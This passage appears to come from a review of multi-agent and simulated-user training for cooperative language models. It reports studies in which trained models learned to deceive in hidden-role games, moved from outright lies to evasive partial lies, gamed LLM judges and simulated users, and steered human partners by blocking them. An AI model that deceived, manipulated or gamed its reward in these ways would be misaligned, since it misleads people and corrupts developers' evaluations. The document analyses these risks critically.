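The researchers' conclusion that their model did not learn to exploit the judge, GPT-4o, seems too strong. They base it on the model's scores also improving with five different judges, five different partners and human raters. But adding the other two rewards raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 and people's by only 0.09, and the other judges were also language models, which may share GPT-4o's biases. People did prefer the new method to SOTOPIA-π, and their ratings of individual conversations correlated more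 closely with GPT-4o's (0.87, up from 0.67). GPT-4o's ratings seem to have become too high overall while still distinguishing better conversations from worse ones.

Another surprising result is that training only on the relationship reward raised the goal score to 7.24, as much as training on the goal itself. Being pleasant may help characters get what they want, or GPT-4o may give higher marks on everything to characters who sound warm. Human ratings of the model trained only on the relationship reward would help distinguish these explanations.

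Goal completion doesn't measure cooperation, even when it is judged perfectly. Sam's reward depends on whether Mia agrees to the trip, even though she may have had good reasons to decline. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better outcome. The relationship score gives Sam some reason to treat Mia well, but it only reflects damage that shows before the conversation ends.

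### Games with rules that decide the winner

When a game's rules determine the reward, a model can't earn it through flattery. Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *PLAYPEN*, trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters on word games, including Taboo, in which one player has to get the other to say a word such as "ugly" without using words such as "unattractive". A program checks the clues and the answer, and the players succeed or fail together, so the clues have to make sense to the other player. Imitating good games made the model better at new rounds of the same games but worse at other skills. Reinforcement learning brought more balanced improvements without those losses.

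*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses games with more players and opposing teams, in which the majority must find the hidden side. In Werewolves, two werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and four villagers try to vote them out by day. One villager, the Seer, can check one player each night to learn whether they are a werewolf. In Undercover, most players have the same secret word and two have a related one, and everyone has to describe their word without naming it. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to guess.

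The researchers first trained Qwen3 models to imitate the turns of stronger models in games those models had won. They then used reinforcement learning. The learner took one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model were its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, played the opposing team. Each update used eight games from each of 36 starting positions. The reward for all the learner's turns in a game depended on whether its team won or lost, compared with the results of the other seven games from the same position. By the main evaluation, the learner had played nearly 52,000 games.

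In the tests, the trained model controlled a whole team against Gemma. The held-out games, Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, also have hidden roles but did not appear in training. The table gives win rates.

| | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

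The best prompting method, the strategy guide, added about 6 points on average across the six games. Reinforcement learning added far more, including in games the model had not trained on. Models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters also won more than 80% of the games they trained on, though reinforcement learning added only 4 and 7 points in the other games.

Every run improved on the trained games, so that result is solid. The 54.4% on held-out games is less reliable, because the researchers picked the point in training where the model scored best on those same games. With further training, its score fell to 44.7%. A second run with the same settings reached 51.4% early on, then dropped to 38.1%, about the untrained model's score. Ten more runs used half as many games per update and averaged 45.8% at a fixed point in training. A gain of about 6 points over imitation is therefore more realistic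 than 15.

Training one seat at a time also worked better than training a whole team or both teams. When the learner controlled its whole team, it did equally well on the games it trained on but reached only about 47% on the held-out ones. When it controlled both teams, training broke down after about 90 updates. With one seat, the learner's teammates don't change while it learns, which probably makes it easier to tell whether its own play helped, though He and colleagues did not test that explanation.

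### Whether hidden-role games teach cooperation or deception

The majority has to share information and coordinate its votes, while the hidden side has to mislead it. The same model learned to do both, but the skills held up differently against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had not met in training. These win rates cover all six games:

| | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
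| Majority against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority against the new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side against the new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority's improvement carried over almost completely. In Werewolves, Seers revealed what they had found in 63% of their speeches, up from 35%, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, also up from 35%. Some of this coordination was crude. In one game, the Seer said that two players were pushing for Shirley to be targeted, and the other villagers, including Shirley herself, repeated the speech word for word. They won because copying a teammate is a good way to align votes, but it would be a poor habit in a meeting where people need to hear independent opinions.

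When playing on the hidden side, the model deceived more carefully. It accused players it knew to be innocent in 34% of its speeches, up from 22%, and made plainly false statements less often. A suspicion is harder to disprove than a false statement, which other players can check against the record of the game.

A similar change appeared outside the games when He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. Over the course of training, the share of conversations with outright lies fell from 47% to 31%, but the share with partial lies, such as evasion, rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. A developer who counted only false statements would have concluded that the model had become more honest.

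So these games train models to cooperate within a team and deceive outsiders. The deception worked only against the opponent the model had practised on, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers suggest training against a wider range of opponents to make learned skills more general, and that would probably make the deception more general too. Training the learner only in majority roles might keep most of the benefit. It would still need opponents skilled at deception, but they could be separate models that nobody deploys.

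Developers can also reward particular social skills instead of winning. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewarded agents for reading other players correctly and for influencing them, and used the win rate only as a check. In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. A developer could reward only accurate reading, which would at least avoid directly rewarding manipulation.

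Competition may also teach some cooperation on its own. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model played every participant in a conversation, and training in competitive settings encouraged collaborative behaviour. That fits what the villagers learned, since a team has to cooperate to win. The result gives less reason to expect a model to be considerate towards people on the other side.

### Combining several people's preferences

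When people disagree about what they want, the rules of a game can't settle which results are good. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, is one of the most thorough attempts to learn from several people at once (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). It helps a small group agree on a statement about a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

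Each member first writes an opinion in private, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. A ranked-choice election based on the predicted rankings picks the winner. Members then rank the best few statements themselves, criticise their favourite, and get a revised set. The system learned from earlier groups' statements and rankings, so its training data record how several people judged the same text.

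More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments. In 75 groups, one of the six members acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled human. The machine's statements were also longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length.

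Group members also moved closer to agreement. The difference between the shares of members for and against a position grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change. But in an exploratory analysis, views converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement had won. So having a mediator who hears everyone privately may matter more than whether the mediator is a machine.

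A group can become more united by ignoring its minority, so Tessler and colleagues measured how much each side's opinions influenced the machine's statements. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statements. Their influence rose to 36% in the statements revised after criticism. People preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, groups ranked revisions higher when the machine had received their criticisms than when it had not. The main results held in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

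The system's reward model was a version of Chinchilla, an old and fairly small model, yet it worked better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that the researchers only prompted. The follow-up essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* attributes this mainly to fine-tuning on people's preferences for this task, which may be the system's most useful lesson for anyone training a model. However, the researchers used the predicted rankings to choose among drafts and did not train the drafting model on them by reinforcement learning.

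### The average member and the worst-off member

Any system of this kind needs a rule for combining preferences. Suppose the family planning a holiday has two draft statements, one for a beach house at the bottom of two hundred steps and one for a hotel by a lake. A reward model predicts how strongly each person would agree, from 1 to 7:

| | Father | Mother | Daughter | Son | Grandmother | Average | Lowest |
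|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach house | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5.8 | 2 |
| Lake hotel | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 4 |

A rule that maximises the average picks the beach house. A rule that looks only at the least satisfied person picks the hotel. A developer could also combine the two, giving the lowest score a weight of w and the average a weight of 1 − w:

- Beach house: 5.8(1 − w) + 2w = 5.8 − 3.8w
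- Lake hotel: 5.0(1 − w) + 4w = 5.0 − w

The hotel wins when w is above 2/7, or about 0.29. A model trained on the combined score would learn to recommend different holidays to the same family, with the same preferences, depending on w.

Rules that use the strength of preferences also give people a reason to exaggerate. If the son claims that he would rate the hotel at 1, its lowest score falls below the beach house's, and the rule that protects the worst-off person now picks the beach house, as he wanted. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine compared rules ranging from one based on the group's average to one based on its most dissenting member. The later system uses only the order in which people rank the statements, partly because of such problems. With two statements, this is a simple majority vote, so the son gains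 nothing by exaggerating. But the beach house wins by four votes to one, and the grandmother's strong objection counts for no more than the son's mild preference.

The criticism round may help her more than any voting rule. She can write that she cannot manage the steps, and the next drafts may include a beach house on level ground.

*Deep mechanism design*, a review of work on using AI to design social and economic policies, says that researchers who train a system on people's votes must also choose whose preferences to include and which rule to use. It warns that a simple majority rule can shut out people with legitimate minority views. The Habermas Machine is also limited because it does not check facts, so a misinformed group can get a misinformed statement that everyone endorses.

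Later discussions consider larger groups and what a machine leaves out. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Members of these groups never spoke to each other, which spared them social pressure but gave them little chance to build trust.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that maximising endorsement in a very large group might produce short, bland statements. It proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in further rounds. People could check the result at every stage. However, a minority spread evenly across the tables could lose out. If 10% of the residents object to a plan, each table has about one objector. If every table's statement gives that objection a single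 polite clause, the later rounds may drop it.

The same essay proposes showing participants the machine's predictions so that they can correct them. This would matter even more if a developer used the predictions as a reward for training. In the Habermas Machine, people still rank the final statements themselves, so the usual harm from a wrong prediction is that they miss out on a better draft. A model trained on thousands of predicted rankings would have no such check, and could learn to write statements that the reward model wrongly predicts people will like, much as the SOTOPIA models learned to score well with their judge. The essay also notes that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English, so these people could have an equal vote in the simulated election and still get less of what they want.

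## Whether simulated partners prepare a model for real people

Unlike the training of the Habermas Machine, most multi-agent training has no human participants. Developers can't easily find people for thousands of long practice conversations, so they use copies of the model or simulated users instead. The model may then learn to cooperate with partners that behave unlike anyone it will meet.

### Private conventions

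Self-play has worked well in games such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because a strategy that can match the best possible opponent does at least as well, on average, against a weaker one. This doesn't extend to cooperative games, where a partner who does something unexpected can lower the score for both players.

Suppose two cooks share a narrow kitchen. They earn 10 points if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing if they collide. Two copies of an agent that happen to settle on the left will earn 10 points every time, so training won't push them to switch. If 80% of people keep right, this agent will average 2 points with people. An agent trained with a realistic sample of people would keep right and average 8. Both agents score 10 with copies of themselves, so a developer who tested them only that way couldn't tell them apart.

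Researchers study this problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players cook soup in a pot, plate it and deliver it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced this version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained a simple model to imitate the players. They then trained one agent with copies of itself and another with the imitation model as its partner. The agent trained with copies of itself did very well with those copies but much worse with people. The agent trained with the imitation model was generally a better partner for people.

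*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes Fictitious Co-Play, a DeepMind method that needs no records of human play. The researchers trained many separate pairs of agents, which settled on different conventions, and saved early, half-trained and finished versions of each. A new agent then learned to play with all the saved versions, which no longer changed. The half-trained versions got it used to clumsy partners, and the variety kept it from relying on any one convention. It scored higher with people than agents trained by ordinary self-play did, and people preferred playing with it.

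In the kitchen example, training with a collection of partners, half of whom keep left and half right, would teach an agent to watch which way its partner goes. That works if the partner's habit is in the collection and the agent has time to notice it. Partners have few possible habits in a kitchen, but an enormous number in conversation. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) cite earlier experiments in which agents that learned to communicate through self-play invented codes nobody else could read, and even agents that started from human language gradually drifted away from it.

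Meta's CICERO (2022) used human records to prevent this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Meta trained its language model on messages from more than 40,000 online games between people. It also penalized the planner for straying from moves that people would be likely to make, much as the penalty β keeps an assistant close to its starting point. In 40 games in an online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. The human records made its moves sensible to its allies and its messages readable, while the planner could still look for better moves than the typical player's.

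### Language models that practised on themselves

Today's language models are already trained on a great deal of human conversation, so they might need fewer safeguards against developing private conventions. Liao and colleagues tested this in Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players negotiate over a total of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can earn at most 10 points. The players exchange messages and then submit their claims separately. If the claims are incompatible, both players get nothing.

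If X is the value of what a player receives and Y the value of what the other receives, the player's reward is:

R = X + λ · Y

With λ = 0, each player is scored only on its own items but still needs a deal. With λ = 1, the game is fully cooperative, and with λ = −1 it is strictly competitive. In each round of training, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games. The researchers kept the dialogues that scored above average, fine-tuned the model to imitate them, and repeated this up to ten times. Sixty paid workers then played 1,175 games against models from different rounds and earned a bonus for every point they scored.

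| Average score | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Fully cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Scores with people therefore rose about sixfold in the first game and two and a half times in the second. This is evidence that self-play can prepare a language model for people. But GPT-3.5 was very poor before this training. Its copies reached a valid deal in only 6.8% of games, and it often invented items or forgot what its own were worth. GPT-4, without self-play training, averaged 4.3 and 8.8 in the two games with copies of itself. Much of what GPT-3.5 learned was to follow the rules and stick to the facts, which helps with any partner. Liao and colleagues found no sign that it had learned negotiating tactics or deeper strategy.

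The model still did worse with people than with copies of itself on the harder part of the task. After ten rounds of cooperative training, 89.6% of games between copies ended in a division where neither player could do better without the other doing worse, compared with 38% of games with people. The researchers attributed some of the failures to reach a deal to human error. The model's cooperative dialogues had also become much longer, which may tire a worker who is paid by the game, though not a copy of the model.

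Training on records of human play was also surprisingly efficient. In the game with λ = 0, GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 300 successful games between people had an average score of 4.8 when playing with people, about the same as with self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play after the fine-tuning raised the average to 5.7. Combining human data with self-play, as CICERO had, gave the best results.

When the researchers started from games written by GPT-4 instead, the model's score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 after two rounds of self-play, then dropped to 3.6 after a third. Its score with copies of itself fell only from 5.8 to 5.6 in that third round, so a developer who tracked only self-play would have missed the problem. These are averages from a limited number of games, so the size of the drop with people is uncertain.

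Self-play worked worst in the strictly competitive game, where the theory behind it is strongest. The models got better at reaching deals with their copies but showed no improvement against GPT-4, and in early trials they regularly failed to reach deals with people. Rational opponents have no reason to talk in such a game, so it may be a bad one for teaching conversation. Still, the result suggests that self-play worked better in the other two games partly because the players shared an interest in reaching a deal.

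### Ampersand and its simulated users

Copies of an assistant are odd substitutes for its users because they all behave like assistants. The essay *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* argues that practice with a model that hasn't been trained to be human-like teaches only narrow ways of collaborating with other models. The alternative is to practice with user simulators. In the most obvious setup, which *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?* describes, the simulated user has a goal, talks to the assistant, and then judges whether it achieved that goal.

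humans&, the start-up that wants models to learn from long interactions among groups, has taken this approach much further. Its Ampersand v0.1, from October 2026, is a version of the language model GLM-5.3 that the company trained in long simulations populated by its own user simulator, Persimmon. This tackles the problem of delayed results that made real teams such a poor source of reward, because a simulated project can run for months of story time in far less real time, and can start again from the same point.

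humans& reports gains in simulations that cover several months. The people whose results improved were all simulated, however. If Persimmon's characters forgive a missed deadline more readily than real colleagues do, or follow good advice more reliably, then Ampersand's results will look better than they would in an office. The company also acknowledges that the model sometimes coaches people when they don't want it to, and that it scored below Anthropic's Claude Fable on a test of teamwork.

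The lower score doesn't show that the training failed, because the two models had different starting points. Comparing Ampersand with GLM-5.3 would isolate what the simulations added, and the comparison would be most useful if both models worked in real teams for several weeks.

humans& also gave its simulators a Turing test with several users, in which judges try to tell simulated people from real ones. Persimmon scored 18% and a stronger version, Persimmon Ultra, 48%. If 50% is the score at which judges are guessing, Ultra is nearly indistinguishable from a person and the ordinary Persimmon usually gives itself away. Even a perfect score would leave a large question open, since a character can sound entirely human and still react differently from the person it stands for.

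### Sounding like a person and reacting like one

Wu, Choi and colleagues at Stanford (2026) measured how much simulated people differ from real ones. In *HumanLM*, they tried to predict what particular people would write, using 216,000 real responses from about 26,000 people. The responses included comments on news videos, book reviews, opinions on other people's family conflicts, and work emails. For most of the data, a language model first wrote a profile of each person from their earlier responses, and the simulators then had to respond to later material as that person.

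The obvious way to simulate people is to fine-tune a model to imitate their real responses. Wu and colleagues found that models trained this way copied people's tone well but often took the opposite side. For example, if someone mocks a policy with a cheerful emoji, the simulator might use cheerful emojis too but support the policy. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for matching the person's style in every sentence, but only a few words reveal what the person thinks.

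Another option is to have a language model judge how well the whole response matches the real one, and to use that score as a reward. A single score is ambiguous, though. One attempt might get the person's anger right and their opinion wrong, while another gets the opinion right and the anger wrong, and both could receive the same mark. HumanLM, the group's own method, separates them:

1. The simulator sometimes has to state only one aspect of the person's reaction. There are six: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and way of communicating. For stance it might write "disagrees with the policy".
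2. A judge compares several such statements with the person's real response and scores them side by side.
3. At other times the simulator reasons about these aspects and then writes a full response, which the judge scores in the same way.
4. Reinforcement learning uses both kinds of score.

The researchers used one company's model as the judge in training and a different company's model in testing, to reduce the chance that a simulator would score well just by learning what one judge rewards. The scores below are averages over six datasets, where 100 is a complete match.

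| Simulator | Match with real responses |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 9.5 |
| Trained to imitate responses | 6.5 |
| Rewarded for matching the whole response | 10.3 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

Training the simulator by imitation made it worse than not training it. HumanLM did best on every dataset, by 16.3% on average over the strongest alternative, but its overall score of 13.2 is still low. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since nobody would write exactly the same comment twice. The most important result for training assistants is that HumanLM scored 25.6 on opinions about personal problems but only 6.7 on work emails and 6.1 on conversations with AI assistants, which are the closest to what a simulated colleague or user has to do. It had no profile of the person in the assistant conversations, which probably explains part of its low score there.

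Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to respond to a Reddit post and then compare their response with three simulated ones. Participants judged HumanLM's the most similar in 41.4% of cases, against 30.6% for an untrained model that reasoned first and 27.9% for a model rewarded on whole responses. This lead is modest, since choosing at random would give each model about 33%. The untrained model also sounded almost as human as HumanLM, with 72.1% of participants rating it at least "quite natural" compared with 76.6% for HumanLM.

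### Drift, sameness and exploitable flaws

Those tests involved one response at a time, but a simulated colleague has to stay in character for months. Ellmo's *Research Area 10*, a company's summary of research on simulated buyers, describes tests with conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 turns. Simulators with ordinary fine-tuning appeared consistent in short conversations but lost their character in long ones. Only a simulator trained on scores for whole conversations remained consistent. The page doesn't establish how reliable those scores are, because human raters agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, and their ratings were therefore a weak standard for checking the automatic judge.

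Drift would be particularly damaging in training for cooperation. Suppose a simulated grandmother refuses any holiday with steps, but after forty messages becomes as agreeable as the assistant. The assistant then gets a good reward for repeatedly suggesting a beach house with steps, and learns that persistence works. *Models are Worse at Persona-Following than You Think* examines this kind of fault in simulated laptop shoppers, each with a personality, a level of knowledge, a starting mood and some dealbreakers. A good simulated shopper has to respect the dealbreakers when making purchases, not just mention them.

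Simulators may also have too little information about the person. Profiles have gaps because people keep things private or have only just joined. HumanLM's *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators* recommends leaving out parts of the profile during training so that the simulator learns to work without them. This makes the simulator more robust but can't recover the missing facts. If the grandmother has never mentioned her knees, the simulator has to base its answers about them on what people like her usually say.

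Simulated users can also be too similar to one another. A language model told to act as a user tends to be clear, patient and direct, so an assistant can practise with many differently named characters who all explain themselves well. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side of a conversation. When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in coding and mathematics problems, the success rate of the assistant, also GPT-4o, fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The assistant was the same in both cases, so the higher figure depended partly on an unusually helpful user.

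However, a simulated partner that makes the task harder isn't necessarily accurate. On Wu and colleagues' test with assistant conversations, UserLM scored 2.5 and HumanLM scored 6.1, though their aims differ somewhat, since UserLM imitates users in general. An assistant may need to practice with simulated users who are varied enough to prepare it for surprises and accurate enough for it to learn what would help each person. The HumanLM paper leaves variety to future work.

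Reinforcement learning makes all these faults worse, because it searches for whatever raises the reward. Suppose an assistant has two ways to get a family to agree on a plan:

| | Simulated families that agree | Real families that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about everyone's needs, then propose | 80% | 75% |
| Say that everyone else has already agreed | 95% | 40% |

The simulator is almost accurate for the first approach, and a developer who checked it on ordinary conversations would be satisfied. But training will select the second approach, for which the simulator is badly wrong. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* similarly warns that, with enough training, a model will find any wording that forces a simulated user to cooperate, even if people would not. Piche and colleagues saw something like this when a small model learned to tell GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock.

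When the simulated user also decides whether the conversation succeeded, a single fault in the simulator can distort both the practice conversations and the score. According to HumanLM, reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing what the developer wanted) also affects the training of the simulators themselves, and faulty judges are not its only cause. Developers could reduce the danger by regularly replacing the simulator, mixing several kinds, and testing promising behaviour on people before rewarding more of it. Testing on people brings back some of the cost that simulators were meant to save, but a few hundred real conversations cost much less than a few million.

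### Learning from recordings how to steer a partner

A model can also learn directly from recordings of people, without a simulated partner and without merely copying what the people did. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) did this in *Overcooked* in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In offline reinforcement learning, the model uses a fixed set of records to estimate how much each action is worth, then chooses the better ones. They wanted to know whether an agent could learn to change what its human partner does, even if nobody in the recordings had tried to influence a partner.

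The method estimates a value Q for taking action a in situation s. For each recorded step, in slightly simplified notation, it moves the estimate towards:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the situation that follows and a′ the agent's next action. Hong and colleagues used a version that also lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the records, since the model might otherwise overestimate how well untried actions would work.

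This lets an agent combine parts of different games. Suppose a soup delivered by the human partner is worth 10 points and γ is 0.9. In one recording, a person picks up a plate from the counter and delivers the soup, so having a plate near the partner gets a value of about 9. In another, someone puts a plate down on a counter to get onions instead. That earned nothing at the time, but it led to a situation worth 9, so putting the plate down gets a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent learns that it can get its partner to serve by leaving a plate beside them, though no pair in the recordings ever passed a plate that way.

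In the tests with people, the agent had a goal its partner didn't know about. In one kitchen, soup was worth double if the human delivered it. In the other, soup made only from tomatoes was worth double. Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* reports that the agents averaged 220 points in the first kitchen, about 50% more than the best alternative, and 165 in the second, about twice the best alternative's score. The alternatives were agents that imitated all the recorded players, agents that imitated only the best, and agents that ignored the recordings and practised with each other.

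One outside researcher quoted by Science News said that 20 recorded games of 1,200 steps each were enough. A model can therefore learn more about how partners respond from fixed records than critics of such records think, if its learning method can combine what different people did. This is easier in *Overcooked* because a player has only six possible actions and the same situations keep coming up. Two conversations rarely pass through the same point, so it is much harder to join the first half of one to the second half of another. Stefanos Nikolaidis, another outside researcher, wished the study had documented more carefully how the agents changed people's behaviour.

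### Where help becomes manipulation

Hong and colleagues then gave the agent an estimate of its partner's current strategy, based on the partner's past behavior. This raised scores by roughly another 50% on average. In the tomato game, the agent learned to block the onions until its partner stopped going for them. Because the partner's habit had changed, the agent could then do other things.

Leaving a plate beside someone and blocking their path both raised the team's score, and nothing in the reward separated the two. But a player can ignore a plate, while blocking keeps them from getting the onions, and they may never find out why. Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 *Overcooked* study, told Science News that blocking could count as coercion, and that the field has no established way for people to tell a system which kinds of influence they accept. For example, someone might accept an AI arguing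 for a strategy but not forcing it on them.

The agent in the kitchen could be excused for steering its partner silently because it couldn't speak. A language model can, so an assistant that knows tomato soup earns more can say so and let its partner decide. If an assistant could explain its reason but steers the person silently, it has probably gone beyond helping. This rule isn't perfect, since a good host puts the glasses near the guests without explaining why. It works best when the choice matters a lot or when the person would object if they knew.

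It also matters whose goal the influence serves. The cooks shared a score, so steering the partner raised the partner's score too. Hong suggested to Science News that the method might learn to increase charitable donations, a goal chosen by the charity. Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist at Stanford, suggested that it could improve the reminders from fitness apps, where the person has chosen the goal. Brunskill also pointed to recommendation systems that could turn us into "people who buy more or watch more", where the company gains and the change in the person lasts.

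That lasting influence is the hardest to judge by asking people whether they are satisfied. Science News describes earlier work in which reinforcement learning led recommendation systems to shift users' preferences towards ones that were easier to predict and satisfy. Users might sincerely approve of the system after their preferences had shifted. To detect the change, a developer would have to ask them beforehand what they wanted, or compare them with similar people the system had not influenced.

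Developers could put some limits into the reward. In the kitchen, this might be:

R = team's points − c · (number of times the agent blocks its partner)

If c is large enough, blocking is no longer worthwhile but leaving out a plate still is. A program can count blocked moves on a grid, but it would be much harder for it to count how often an assistant omitted an option or mentioned the deadline too many times. A simulated user is a poor measure of such behavior unless it reacts to it as negatively as a person would.

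Ampersand's unwanted coaching is a mild example of the same difficulty. Rewarding a model for how a project turns out months later encourages it to change how people work, and coaching would earn even more reward if simulated colleagues accepted the advice and improved. humans& hasn't shown that this caused Ampersand's coaching. Real colleagues might also benefit from some of the coaching, but they can get annoyed, stop reading the messages, or ask for the assistant to be removed from the group.

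## How norms form and spread among trained agents

Colleagues who stop reading an assistant's messages because it keeps coaching them are enforcing a norm. Many of the shared patterns of behaviour that groups of AI agents settle into are only habits or conventions, though researchers tend to call them all norms. A developer should know this before training a model on such patterns.

### Habits, conventions and norms

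A group shares a habit if its members behave alike but each would do the same without the others. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source. A convention solves a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on. Each driver keeps left because the others do, and nobody gains by switching alone. An enforced norm can require members to do something they would rather not, such as catching fewer fish, and it lasts because the others react when somebody breaks it. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on norms and language models, points out that enforcement can stabilise almost any rule, including dress codes that do nothing for the group's welfare.

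Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for a norm, none of which requires knowing what goes on inside the agents. Behaviour has to become more uniform. The uniformity should normally disappear when researchers remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other. And similar groups should be able to settle on different behaviours. High-speed trading fails the last test, because competition pushes every market towards the fastest trades that technology allows. Pricing algorithms in a simulated market come much closer to passing. They learned to keep prices high, at their customers' expense, and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars, and the prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs.

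These tests do not separate conventions from enforced norms, since one of Anagnou and Salge's examples is driving on the left, a convention. To tell them apart, one can ask whether a member would gain by deviating if nobody reacted.

How long a pattern lasts also depends on where the agent stores it. Training changes the model's parameters, and that change persists in every later conversation. An agent can also pick up a pattern from its context, the text it is currently working from, but it loses the pattern when that text is gone.

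### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained small networks from scratch in a game about growing berries. Berries come in red, green and blue, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents get double points for red berries and the other half for green. Planting takes time, so each agent does better if it eats while the others plant. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, which makes free-riders easy to spot. Agents can zap each other, and a second zap soon after the first costs the target 10 points.

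The researchers gave each agent two additions to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. **A prediction of disapproval.** All agents see a public record of who had the chance to zap whom, and who did. Each one uses it to train a classifier, a network that estimates how likely the group is to punish what the agent is looking at.
2. **A reason to punish as the group does.** An agent that zaps gets a bonus, α, if its classifier puts that likelihood at 50% or more. Otherwise it pays a penalty, β, which in most experiments was twice as large.

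The classifiers and the bonus create a feedback loop. Suppose that early in training, by chance, agents zap grey agents slightly more often than red ones. The classifiers learn this pattern, the bonus leads everyone to zap grey agents, and agents learn to plant red berries to avoid being zapped. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier concentrated more on a single colour and earned more reward, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. They zapped each other about as often as groups without it, so the improvement came from whom they zapped.

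This is an enforced norm, and the agents learned it in their parameters. It was arbitrary, because some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Once the others punish any agent that plants a different colour, an agent that prefers red berries can do little alone to change the norm.

However, the researchers built in the motive to punish along with the group, so the experiment shows how a group can settle on what to punish, but not why a self-interested agent would punish at all. They also had to stop training the classifiers partway through. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then got worse, possibly because once agents stop misbehaving, nobody punishes them, and the classifier forgets what the group disapproved of.

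Developers who train on group records could have a similar problem, since a well-behaved team's records contain few examples of behavior it would not tolerate. People's sanctions are also much harder to recognize than a zap. According to *Reading the Room*, people usually respond with silence, avoid the person or stop cooperating, without mentioning the rule. A model trying to infer a group chat's local norms may see only that nobody answered its last message.

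### How a pointless rule can help

Agents can also learn to enforce a rule that somebody else has written. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an apparently pointless rule can help a group enforce the rules that matter (*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, 2022). A 2021 manuscript of the same study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, describes the experiment in detail.

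Eight agents gather berries of 24 colours, and each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but only 100 steps after an agent eats it does the poison reduce the value of every further berry to 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it has little chance of working out which colour was poisonous. Agents without any rules never learned to avoid the poison.

In another version of the game, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. Eating one marks an agent with a colour change that the other agents can see but it cannot. An agent that zaps a marked agent gains 15 points and the target loses 35, while an agent that zaps an unmarked one loses 20. The poison does its harm after a delay, but the taboo adds a penalty that comes soon after eating. Agents learned to avoid the poison, and the group earned more overall, even though each punishment reduced its total by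 20 points.

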